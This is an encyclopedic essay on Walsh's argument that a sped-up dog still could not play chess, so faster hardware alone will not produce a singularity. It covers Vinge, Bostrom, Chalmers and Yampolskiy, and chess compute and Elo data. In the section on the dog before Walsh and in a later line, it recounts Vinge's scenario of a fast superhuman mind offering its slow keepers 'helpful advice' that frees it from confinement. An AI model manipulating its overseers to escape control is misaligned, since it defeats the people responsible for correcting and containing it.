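# Toby Walsh's fast-thinking dog argument

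## The argument and where the dog came from

The fast-thinking dog argument is an objection to the idea that faster computers will, by themselves, lead to runaway machine intelligence. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, put it forward in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that speeding up a dog's brain, by any amount, only produces a dog that thinks faster, and that "a faster thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess". He thinks that more speed alone doesn't make machines more intelligent either.

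According to *The Singularity May Be Near*, a point-by-point reply by Yampolskiy (2017), Walsh first presented the paper that February at a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix, Arizona. The dog argument is the first of six and takes up three short paragraphs, one of them a quotation. All six are against runaway growth, but Walsh still predicts in the same paper that machines will overtake people within 30 or 40 years.

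### The singularity and Moore's law

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam brought the word "singularity" into the discussion in a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity", after which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In 1965 I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked as a cryptographer at Bletchley Park, proposed a way this could happen. He argued that a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good's argument depends only on what the machine can do and doesn't mention how fast it thinks.

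Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the idea famous. His bibliography, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 column in *Omni* as the first printed version. The influential version was *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The futurist Ray Kurzweil later brought the idea to a wide public and set the date at around 2045.

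LessWrong, a discussion site, distinguishes three ideas of the technological singularity. They are Kurzweil's accelerating change, Vinge's event horizon, past which nobody can predict what happens, and Good's intelligence explosion. Walsh defines the singularity as the point at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, whose intelligence then grows exponentially and soon exceeds the human level by orders of magnitude. His definition combines Good's self-improving machine with the exponential curves that Kurzweil relies on.

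Walsh adds two mathematical quibbles. The first is that exponential growth never reaches a singularity in the mathematical sense, which is a point where a function stops being finite and well defined, as 1/(1 − *t*) does at *t* = 1. The function 2<sup>*t*</sup> gets very large, but it has a finite value and slope at every *t*. The second is that an exponentially growing quantity becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so whether intelligence "explodes" depends on how one measures it. Walsh leaves that question open and assumes that some reasonable scale exists.

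Exponential growth looked plausible to many people because computing hardware had already shown it. Moore's law, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which amounts to roughly a thousandfold increase in twenty years. Markoff (2016), writing in *The New York Times*, described the notion of the singularity as "predicated on Moore's Law". Vinge's forecast supports this description, since he based the thirty-year figure largely on the hardware trend.

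One common way to argue from faster chips to machine intelligence was to estimate the computing power of a brain and work out when machines would match it. In a FAQ for the World Transhumanist Association, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) multiplied about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 10<sup>3</sup> synapses each, 10<sup>2</sup> firings a second and ten instructions per signal to get 10<sup>17</sup> instructions per second. A lower estimate by the roboticist Hans Moravec was 10<sup>14</sup>. IBM was then building Blue Gene/L, which it expected to run at about 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and Bostrom thought it quite likely that human-equivalent hardware would arrive within little more than a couple of decades.

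A bolder version of the argument left out the brain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the risks of AI, posted it in November 1996 to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. He assumed that computing power doubles every two years of researchers' time. Once the researchers are themselves computers, each doubling makes them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long by the calendar. The total time in years is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which adds up to 4. Computing power therefore goes to infinity four years after machines reach human equivalence, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense too. Yudkowsky added that this required no increase in smartness, only "recursive Moore's Law". The economist Robin Hanson replied in the same thread, and Hanson (1996) opened with the objection "Computer power does not equal smartness."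 Walsh used the dog to make the same point nearly twenty years later.

Some proponents did argue from speed to a singularity, though Yudkowsky later said that the singularity he cared about had little to do with Moore's law. Others were more careful. Bostrom listed software as a separate requirement alongside hardware, and Vinge expected writing the software to be tricky, with many false starts. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* later raised the possibility, as a form of Murphy's law, that the best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of the power of the hardware underneath it. Hardware that doubled in power every two years would then improve software by the same fixed amount every two years, so software progress would be steady rather than runaway.

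### The dog before Walsh

Walsh credits the dog to Vinge, who introduced it while discussing a different question, whether people could keep a superhuman machine locked up. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year for the prisoner would be about half a minute for the masters. Over some years of thinking, Vinge argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for this kind of mind, which is equivalent to a human one but runs faster.

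Strong superhumanity would be more than that. Vinge admitted it was hard to say how, and used the dog to show that there must be a difference: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" The expected answer is no. A strongly superhuman mind might be as far beyond a person as a person is beyond a dog, in which case no amount of extra time would close the gap. Vinge complained that most speculation about superintelligence pictured only the weak kind, and thought the strong kind was the better guide to what a singularity would bring.

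Right after the question, Vinge added in brackets that if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind and *then* ran it at high speed, "we might see something different". Speed might therefore do a great deal for a dog, but only if its mind were altered first. The version printed that winter in the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, keeps the question about the dog but omits the remark about rewiring. Walsh does not rewire the dog in his own argument. His reference list gives the title of the symposium paper but the magazine as the place of publication, so one cannot tell which text he worked from.

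By the late 1990s, the sped-up dog was a stock example on the Extropians list. In October 1997, Bostrom (1997) asked in *Genius dogs* whether a human brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough, and whether a dog's would. Anders Sandberg (1997) replied in *Re: Genius dogs* that speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given time but does not make it better at finding good solutions. Sandberg called the uploaded dog (a dog's brain copied into software) "the archetypal example", since it would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

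Bostrom's message also contained a joke recipe for getting round this. He proposed training twenty poodles to carry out the elementary steps of a Turing machine, a simple abstract device that can in principle perform any computation, with colored lights as input and a push of the paw as output. The poodles would then be uploaded to an enormous computer to run a program for general intelligence, with a majority vote in case one got bored. The kennel as a whole would perform feats of genius. A day later Bostrom called the message "rather silly" and agreed that only the whole system, and none of the dogs, would be superintelligent. The joke still has a serious point, because the poodles contribute speed and obedience while everything clever comes from the program. The scheme therefore amounts to Vinge's rewired dog.

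Bostrom (1998) gave the sober version in *FAQ*, in August 1998. He defined a superintelligence as any intellect far better than the ablest people at nearly everything, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. (The 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest, and calls the merely fast kind speed superintelligence.) The FAQ divides the subject much as Vinge had. Weak superintelligence is a human-like brain running at a faster clock speed. At a thousand times the normal rate, it would have a thousand times as many thoughts in the same period. Strong superintelligence is also better in quality. Bostrom used a dog to explain the difference, writing that however much you sped up its brain, you would not get the equivalent of a human one. Some people think there could similarly be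 minds that no human brain could match at any speed.

Bostrom warned that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut, and gave a reason in 2003. A person who lived long enough, never made a mistake and had plenty of scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Another member of the list, Allsop (1998), disliked the dog example itself, pointing out that the molecules of the early Earth were less intelligent than any dog, yet with enough time and enough parallel trials they had produced dogs and people. But evolution changes the animal as it goes along, so this case shows what long periods of rewiring can do and doesn't affect the argument about an unaltered dog.

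Vinge and Bostrom, both believers in superintelligence, used the dog to argue that there could be minds far beyond a merely fast human one. Walsh used it against the singularity, arguing that fast hardware will not lead to runaway intelligence. These claims are compatible, and Vinge could have accepted Walsh's sentence about chess as it stands. Walsh left out the example of the prisoner in the house, whose mind begins at the human level and becomes formidable through speed alone.

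### Walsh's versions

In the 2016 paper, Walsh begins with the claim he wants to reject, that silicon has a large speed advantage over the brain and that this advantage doubles every two years or so. He then introduces the dog and quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who wrote in 2008 that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity. Most of the quotation is about failed predictions, such as domed cities and jet-pack commuting, and argues that being able to picture a future is no evidence for it. Only the last sentence, in which Pinker writes that processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems", is relevant to speed. It restates Walsh's conclusion without giving any further reason to accept it.

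Walsh's reason is about learning. He grants that Moore's law has helped AI learn faster and from larger data sets, and that faster computers will continue to help. But he says that intelligence, at least in humans, depends on many things besides speed, "including many years of experience and training", and he finds it "not at all clear" that a higher clock speed can let computers bypass this.

The remark about training fits awkwardly with the dog example. That example persuades because a dog seems to have the wrong kind of brain for chess, however long it practices. (Yampolskiy doubts this, and thinks it entirely possible that a dog with thousands of years of training would learn to play decently.) A person who needs ten years of practice already has the right kind of brain and just needs more time. A faster mind could finish that practice sooner if its experience also arrived faster, which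 it may not where learning means waiting for events in the world. So the remark about training is a separate argument, and a weaker one wherever a machine can read or simulate the material.

When Walsh revised the paper for *AI Magazine* in 2017, he left the dog passage unchanged, including the misprint "speed along" for "speed alone". The fuller version is in his later book, *2062: The World That AI Made*, which Scroll.in excerpted. There he notes that the speeds of individual processors may have levelled off, and that computers now gain mostly by doing many things at once. He then asks the reader to imagine speeding up the brain of the family dog. The dog would still not be able to talk, play chess or compose a sonnet, partly because it "doesn't possess complex language". It would still dream of squirrels and sticks, and its thoughts would come faster but not be much deeper.

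The added detail helps by specifying what the dog lacks. It works better for conversation and sonnets than for chess, which computer programs have played very well without any language. The wording is also firmer, since the dog is now unable to play chess, where in 2016 it was only "unlikely" to. Walsh is still cautious about the conclusion, saying only that processing speed alone "probably" won't get us to the singularity.

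### The argument in steps

Walsh never sets the argument out formally. Written as premises and a conclusion, it comes to this:

1. Proponents of the singularity infer growing machine intelligence from growing machine speed.
2. A dog that thought faster still could not play chess (or, in the 2016 wording, would be unlikely to).
3. Machines are like the dog in this respect: running the same system faster does not make it more intelligent.
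4. So speed alone will not bring about the singularity.

The dog is a counterexample to the rule that more speed always means more intelligence, and one counterexample is enough to refute it. A conclusion about computers also requires the claim that machines resemble the dog. Walsh leaves this claim unstated in 2016, and in the book he makes it only with the word "Similarly". An opponent has most reason to resist this step. Good's machine is by definition already better than any person at designing machines, so someone who expects such a machine can agree with everything Walsh writes about dogs and still think that speed would matter enormously once it existed.

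The word "alone" also limits the conclusion. The premises imply that speed is not sufficient, but not that it is unimportant or that speed together with better software would fall short. Superhuman AI remains possible. Yampolskiy also reads the paper this way, as a case against runaway exponential growth by someone who accepts that AI may surpass us. Walsh writes in closing that machines might reach superhuman levels without a singularity, and that we might then "just have to program much of this painfully ourselves".

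## Bostrom's speed superintelligence and whether the dog counts against it

Whether machines resemble the dog depends on which mind one speeds up. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gets a very different result from Walsh because he speeds up a mind that can already play chess, whereas Walsh speeds up a dog, which can't.

### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster", where "much" means several orders of magnitude. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter".

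Bostrom's example of the collective form is MegaEarth, a planet with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom had earlier refused to count the scientific community as a superintelligence, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, suggests that a fast mind can do nearly anything a comparable crowd can, because it can work through the parts of a task one after another. A crowd gains little on a task that doesn't divide into parts.

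Bostrom makes much the same point as Walsh when he uses animals to explain quality superintelligence. Animals lack complex language, plan poorly and have little capacity for abstract reasoning, and he writes that a lack of speed does not fully explain this. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than people do, and chimpanzees and dolphins still fall short of people after intensive training. Bostrom attributes the difference to specific features of human brain architecture. So he would accept the premise about the dog, and he gives reasons for it in a book that Walsh cites. He also suggests that our most celebrated philosophers may be barely able to do philosophy, like dogs walking on their hind legs.

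Walsh cites the book only for its warning that a singularity would threaten humanity. He never uses the term "speed superintelligence" or discusses the chapter, so readers, not Walsh, have used the dog as an argument against Bostrom's fast mind.

### A million-fold speed-up

Bostrom's simplest case of speed superintelligence is a whole brain emulation, a working software copy of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. Bostrom reckons that at ten thousand times the normal rate, it would finish a book in seconds and need only an afternoon to write a doctoral thesis. Four hours at that rate are 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without a break, so the thesis is a fair estimate. At a million times the normal rate, an eight-hour day comes to

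8 × 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 hours, and 8,000,000 ÷ 8,766 hours in a year ≈ 913 years.

Bostrom calls this a millennium of intellectual work. If anything, that is an understatement, because the 913 years count every hour as work, including nights and weekends. At 2,000 working hours a year, the emulation would do 4,000 years of a person's work in one working day.

The world around a fast mind doesn't speed up with it. Bostrom imagines a mind running at ten thousand times normal speed watching a friend drop a teacup. A one-metre fall takes about 0.45 seconds, which would feel like an hour and a quarter (he writes "several hours"). To a mind running a million times faster than normal, a signal crossing the globe at the speed of light would seem to take about as long as a jet flight over the same distance does to us. He therefore expects fast minds to prefer digital work and to talk mostly to other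 fast minds, perhaps in the same building.

This makes the 913 years more useful in some subjects than in others. People become experts through practice, but only where they get good feedback, as Sotala explains in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* He reproduces a list by the psychologist James Shanteau, on which chess masters, mathematicians and physicists perform well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists perform badly. A fast mind could play chess against other fast minds and check its own proofs. But to find out whether a prisoner released today would offend again within a year, it would have to wait a million years of its own time.

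### Whether the dog's failure carries over

The person in Bostrom's example can play chess and do research before anyone speeds up the emulation. The dog fails at chess because it lacks something that more speed wouldn't supply. Its failure therefore gives no reason to expect a person to waste the 913 years, and the inference from dogs to machines doesn't hold for a sped-up emulation of a person.

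Walsh could reply that the emulation is still no more intelligent than the original person. The philosopher David Chalmers would agree. In *The Singularity* (2010), he assumes that speed and intelligence are conceptually independent, so extra speed with no other relevant change doesn't count as extra intelligence. On that definition, Walsh's claim about speed is true of people as well as dogs. But the definition doesn't limit what a faster mind could do. A mind of unchanged intelligence would produce in a day what the original person couldn't produce in a lifetime, and Vinge thought this kind of mind would talk its way out of the house.

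In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter restate Walsh's dog argument more strongly than he did, saying the dog will "never beat a decent human at chess", and reply that the possibility of brain emulation "further undermines" it. They don't explain why, but presumably they have in mind that an emulation starts at the human level.

I think this reply is right about how capable a fast machine could be, but it doesn't fully answer Walsh, who is arguing against runaway growth. Chalmers points out that brain emulation isn't obviously an "extendible" method, meaning one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Past a certain point, copying brains more accurately doesn't make the copies more intelligent. An emulation might help start an intelligence explosion, but some other method would have to supply the added intelligence.

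Everitt and colleagues also cite Sotala for the idea that powerful mental representations could quickly take a machine beyond human intelligence in quality. Walsh can accept this. According to Sotala, animals fail because they can't learn from observations that a person would learn from, even when they get the same opportunities. A machine with better representations would have a different mind from ours, and its advantage would not come from speed.

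### Indirect reach

To argue that a fast mind could lead to a better one, Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly. The three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly. Speed suits long chains of steps that have to be done in order, while a quality superintelligence could solve problems that the other two forms, in practice, could not. Bostrom gives the example of *In Search of Lost Time*, which one writer produced in a cork-lined bedroom and an office building full of hacks probably couldn't have.

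Indirect reach is what a system can achieve given time to build other systems. The three forms of superintelligence have equal indirect reach, because any of them could eventually develop the technology to create the others. A fast human-level mind that can't solve a problem might still design another mind that can, but a fast dog can't do this however much extra time it has. This difference matters more to Walsh's argument than chess does, since his singularity begins with a machine that can redesign itself.

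The argument assumes that we can eventually create some form of superintelligence. Bostrom says openly that present-day humans share this indirect reach only if we can. Walsh attacks this assumption elsewhere in his paper. He complains that people who treat human intelligence as special because it can design new intelligence are assuming their conclusion, since we may not be clever enough to design the machine that would start a singularity. If the design needs an idea that no human-level mind can have, 913 years of thought a day would be as useless to us as to the dog. Chalmers raises a similar possibility, that our ability to create intelligence might run out exactly at the human level, and finds it not very plausible.

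Walsh isn't well placed to press the point very far, because he predicts that AI will reach superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years. If he is right, human-level minds can find a better design in decades. At a million-fold speed-up, forty years pass in about 21 minutes. An emulation would need far longer than that, since Walsh was thinking of a whole research field, and experiments and chip factories wouldn't run any faster. These constraints would delay the design but don't show that it is out of reach. The better mind still might not be able to keep improving itself. Walsh doubts that it could, for the separate reason that being good at a task doesn't make a system good at improving its own ability.

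### The genius dogs exchange

Bostrom had already argued about most of this on the Extropians list in October 1997. His joke about the twenty uploaded poodles relies on the universal Turing machine. A Turing machine repeatedly reads a symbol on a tape, then follows a rule from a fixed table to write a symbol and move one square along. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. According to Church's thesis, it can compute anything that any mechanical procedure can.

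Since a person can also carry out these steps by hand, Bostrom inferred that a sped-up person could be a superintelligence if they ran the right program, such as a general intelligence algorithm or a simulation of a human genius's brain. Poodles could do it too if the instructions were written along the side of the tape, so that they didn't have to remember them, and any dog outvoted by the others received a virtual electric shock.

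Yudkowsky and Sandberg replied within a day. Yudkowsky said a sped-up brain would be a superintelligence if intelligence meant operations per second, but not if it meant smartness. He thought Bostrom was making the same mistake about the poodles that the philosopher John Searle made in his "Chinese room" thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese produces sensible answers by following written rules for handling Chinese characters. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Yudkowsky answered that "it's the program that's intelligent or not", whoever carries out the steps. Sandberg agreed, and compared the dogs to neurons, which aren't intelligent either.

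Given a chess program, the kennel could play chess, though none of the dogs would know it. This doesn't refute Walsh's sentence, which is about a dog thinking for itself. But a computer is more like the kennel than Walsh's dog, because what it can do depends on its program. It can be capable even if its parts are stupid, but making the parts faster doesn't provide the program it needs.

Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer on the list, made the second of these points against Bostrom. Finney wrote that by supposing a superintelligent program, Bostrom had in effect supposed that superintelligence already existed, and that the interesting question was how hard the program would be to create. He also doubted how much extra thinking time would help people. In a June 1996 debate, he had argued that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter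 how long or hard they thought. He had proposed testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from the tests of Mensa, the high-IQ society, though he worried about cheating. Now he asked whether someone sped up a million-fold would be a superintelligence using only "his own native reasoning powers".

Bostrom said yes, provided the person was sufficiently motivated, had been taught a universal intelligence algorithm, and was somehow not driven mad by the lack of sensory interaction. He thought madness would probably set in within a second. By requiring that the person be taught the algorithm, Bostrom conceded most of what Finney was asking about, since an algorithm learned from someone else is not a native reasoning power.

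Bostrom's defence was that the algorithm might be very simple. He hypothesised that an ordinary person who knows a programming language could be taught in less than a week to program superintelligence on an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. One route would be to simulate evolution from the conditions on the early Earth. He thought a clever person might discover some such algorithm in a few months, or even an afternoon, although it would be far too inefficient to use.

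This is an early and very optimistic version of indirect reach, seventeen years before the book. Its weakness, which the later version needn't share, is that the hypothesis assumes an arbitrarily powerful computer, and thinking faster doesn't give anyone such a computer. A sped-up person who knew an extremely inefficient algorithm would still have to find a machine to run it on or find a better algorithm, which again raises Finney's question about how hard that is.

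### Universal explainers

Finney believed that people differ in ways that extra time can't make up for. The physicist David Deutsch denies this. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, able to explain anything that can be explained. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the shortfall, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means some deeper inability, Deutsch thinks Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, and regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural.

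*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes Deutsch as saying that "there can be only one type of person". He guesses that every true AI would also be a person in this sense, and that minds reach universality in a jump. On this view, dogs haven't made the jump, so speed doesn't help them. Once minds have made it, one mind's hardware could be better than another's only in speed and memory. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would then be impossible, and a fast enough human mind with enough memory could understand anything that any mind could. Walsh might like part of this view, because it also rules out an explosion in the quality of intelligence.

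An obvious objection is that many people can't explain difficult things. When Deutsch was asked about this on the Dwarkesh Podcast, with quantum computing as one example, he distinguished brain damage from faults in a person's software. He said a failing that affects 24% of the population is definitely in the software. With this answer he protects the theory but concedes something to Finney. If the wrong mental software can prevent a person from understanding relativity, running that software faster won't help until something changes it.

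The poodles can compute anything that a person can, yet nobody would call them universal explainers. Deutsch doesn't treat computing and explaining as the same ability, but the difference between them means that the universality of computers can't by itself establish that human understanding is universal.

Bostrom's evidence supports the opposite view, though not very strongly. People with congenital amusia can't recognise simple tunes but think normally in most other respects, so at least some talents depend on specialised circuits. There might be valuable talents for which no human has the circuits. Human working memory also holds only four or five chunks at a time. Someone might check every line of an enormous proof on paper and never see why it worked. Deutsch could call that a shortage of memory, while Bostrom could call it a limit on what the person can grasp. It isn't clear what observation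 would decide between them, and the dog example can't, because both expect the dog to fail.

### Speed explosion and intelligence explosion

Chalmers separates two kinds of runaway growth that people often mention together. In a speed explosion, which Yudkowsky described in 1996, machines design faster processors and so become faster designers. Chalmers credits the argument to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. In an intelligence explosion, which Good described, each machine designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers notes that either could happen without the other.

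He also describes what happens if they go together. Suppose that every two years of the designers' own time produces a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After *n* generations, speed has grown by a factor of 2<sup>*n*</sup> and intelligence by 1.1<sup>*n*</sup>, and the calendar time elapsed is 4(1 − 2<sup>−*n*</sup>) years. With his numbers, eight generations look like this:

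| | Speed | Intelligence | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed explosion only | ×256 | unchanged | just under 4 years |
| Intelligence explosion only | unchanged | ×2.1 | 16 years |
| Both | ×256 | ×2.1 | just under 4 years |

The added speed does not increase intelligence, as Walsh would insist, but it shortens the process from sixteen years to four. It also changes the shape of the curve. After *T* years the speed is 1/(1 − *T*/4). With time measured in units of four years, this is the function Walsh gave as his example of a true mathematical singularity. Chalmers accepts that physical laws would stop the process before anything became infinite, but thinks it could still go far beyond human capacities.

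The dog argument works against anyone who expects the first row of the table to produce greater intelligence, but Chalmers doesn't expect that. He thinks the main obstacle to AI is finding the right algorithms, and he uses fast hardware only to argue that the later steps will probably come quickly once machines are more intelligent than people. To argue that those steps will happen at all, he assumes that more intelligent systems are proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. Speeding up a dog doesn't test that assumption, because the dog can't design anything at either speed.

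## Whether more computing produces better thinking

Nobody has sped up a dog's brain, so the premise that a faster dog still couldn't play chess rests on intuition. Yampolskiy writes in his reply to Walsh that the argument will remain speculation until somebody runs the experiment on an accurately simulated dog. He also gives four reasons why the intuition might be wrong.

### Yampolskiy's reply

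Yampolskiy first suggests that a dog might learn chess if it had thousands of years of lessons. He points out that people have taught animals to use some sign language and do basic maths, and that longer training with different methods has let people with learning disabilities master very complex behaviour that others had thought beyond them. Those people already had human brains, so their success is weak evidence about dogs. The animals are better evidence, but basic maths is much simpler than chess. Lessons also change the dog, whereas Walsh's dog only thinks faster. Without an equally fast trainer, it would spend most of those thousands of years waiting between lessons.

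Yampolskiy anticipates the objection that dogs lack the brain structures for language and some other abilities, in which case teaching the dog would fail and it would need millions of years of evolution. He answers that brains are plastic. Some people who are missing most of their brain have near-normal abilities, and others recover from severe damage. These cases suggest that human brain tissue can perform unusual functions, but because that tissue developed in a human, they don't show that a dog's brain could do the same.

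He then points out that most IQ tests have a time limit, so a faster mind would score higher. Extra speed would help a person who runs out of time, but not a dog that can't answer any of the questions. However, Walsh never specifies a scale of intelligence, and speed does count on a timed one.

The last example is the Intel 286, a personal-computer processor from the 1980s. It is too slow to recognise live speech, but Yampolskiy says it could if it were made fast enough. He is right, and the example shows that speed can add a useful ability when an answer is needed by a deadline. But the processor, like Bostrom's poodles, also needs the right program. With that program and enough memory, even a slow 286 could work through a recording overnight. Walsh's dog lacks the equivalent of that program.

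Yampolskiy agrees with Walsh more than these examples suggest. In an earlier paper, which he quotes in the reply, he wrote that faster processors and more memory improve almost any system without making it better at improving itself. He thought a system would need new algorithms to get better at that.

### Three uses of speed

Extra speed can run a fixed mind faster, let a mind learn from more experience in the same time, or help someone search through many possible minds for a better one. Walsh's dog example covers only the first of these. Yampolskiy's thousands of years of lessons are an example of learning, and his millions of years of evolution are an example of searching for a better mind.

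Walsh's dog can't support his remark about years of experience and training, because the remark is about learning and a dog has the wrong brain for chess. He doubts that faster hardware can shorten those years, but in chess it can. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a neural network from scratch on 3.25 million games against itself. This took two and a half days on eight graphics cards, which cost $43.20 to rent. A person playing ten games a day would need about 890 years to play as many. The method suits chess because a computer can simulate the game perfectly, but nobody can simulate a parole hearing that well.

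Walsh gives another example while making a different argument. He writes that recent advances in speech recognition and computer vision came largely from bigger data sets and deeper neural networks, which needed more processing power. The additional computing let those systems learn more and get better at their tasks.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) combined learning with a modest search for better designs by training about 200 networks of different widths and depths to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Jones recorded the best player at each level of training compute. A player with twice its opponent's training compute won about two games in three. The networks with too little training are the closest the experiment comes to Walsh's dog, because they played no better than at random even though every network used the same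 small search to look ahead before moving.

### What speed buys in chess

A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *d* single moves ahead by brute force means examining about 35<sup>*d*</sup> positions. A machine that runs a million times faster can look *x* single moves further, where

35<sup>*x*</sup> = 1,000,000, so *x* = 6 ÷ log<sub>10</sub> 35 ≈ 3.9.

Without pruning, a million-fold speed-up lets a chess program search less than two more moves by each side. Pruning helps, because a program that has found one reply refuting a move needn't examine the other replies. With ideal pruning, searching *d* single moves ahead means examining about 35<sup>*d*/2</sup> positions, and the same speed-up adds about 7.8 single moves. Playing out every line of a game with forty moves a side would mean examining about 10<sup>123</sup> positions, and a million-fold speed-up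 is equivalent to reducing that number only to about 10<sup>117</sup>.

Modern programs get much more depth from their speed by ignoring most lines or examining them only briefly. According to *Useful data*, a page of measurements from the project behind the chess program Stockfish, Stockfish 17 needed about ten times as many positions to reach a nominal depth of 30 as to reach a depth of 20. Brute force would need 35<sup>10</sup> times as many, or nearly three million billion.

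A few extra moves also add a lot of playing strength. Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%. When the Stockfish project gave one copy of the program eight times as long as another, the copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 points, or about 73 for each doubling of time. The copy with less time had a minute per game plus a small allowance for each move. When it started with ten seconds instead, the gain was about 131 points per doubling, judging by the project's figures, so each doubling adds less as the starting time grows.

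Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 rating points, or about 73 per doubling. The team behind IBM's Deep Blue had estimated 200 points for a tenfold increase when planning its hardware. The historical comparison is only indirect evidence about speed, because the programs improved over the same decades as the machines.

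Braun's network shows the effect of extra search on a player that learns nothing new in the meantime:

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,658 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

The highest rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. The two scales aren't quite comparable, but more searching clearly improves this network from amateur to superhuman strength. If playing strength counts as intelligence at chess, then Walsh's general claim that speed alone adds no intelligence is false. This doesn't refute his claim about the dog, because the network, unlike the dog, has already learned to judge positions and has a procedure for using extra time to find better moves.

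But it takes a lot of extra search to make up for weaker judgement. Braun also trained a smaller network, with about a thirteenth as many parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). With 100,000 searches per move it scored 2,873, slightly less than the full network scored with 1,000. Each search takes less computation with the smaller network, so it used less than a hundred times as much computation in total. Similarly, Stockfish 14 needs about six times as long as Stockfish 17 to play equally well in fast games, and about sixteen times as long in slower ones.

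A post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy used chess as evidence against the singularity. Chess computers' ratings rose in a nearly straight line for thirty years while computing power grew exponentially. If designing machines works the same way, a machine's rate of improvement would grow only with the logarithm of its intelligence, and its intelligence after time *T* would grow like *T* log *T*, barely faster than a straight line.

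This is a good reason to doubt that an explosion is inevitable, but it depends on the scale. A gain of 400 Elo points means a tenfold increase in the expected ratio of points won to points lost. A straight-line rise in Elo is therefore exponential growth in that ratio, and ten times the computing power roughly quadruples it. Walsh's own quibble about logarithmic scales applies here too.

### Deep Blue, AlphaZero and a network without search

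Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second with 480 specialised processors. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern program could have played at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994. Deep Blue therefore needed its speed partly because nobody had yet written a program as good as the modern one.

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that it examined 80,000 positions a second, while its opponent, the chess program Stockfish, examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of their 100 games, drew 72 and lost none.

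AlphaZero did not beat Stockfish by using less computing. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, and did far more arithmetic for each position than Stockfish did. DeepMind had also used 5,000 TPUs to generate its practice games. Much of the computing went into learning, which let AlphaZero be more selective about which positions to examine.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network that plays without search. It estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest. Its rating was 2,895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. The network can play without search because the chess program Stockfish searched beforehand to produce its training examples. Stockfish evaluated 15.3 billion moves for a twentieth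 of a second each, which took 8,864 days of computing, or about 24 years. With the same twentieth of a second per legal move, Stockfish was rated 2,713 against programs, so the network had not fully learned what Stockfish's search could find.

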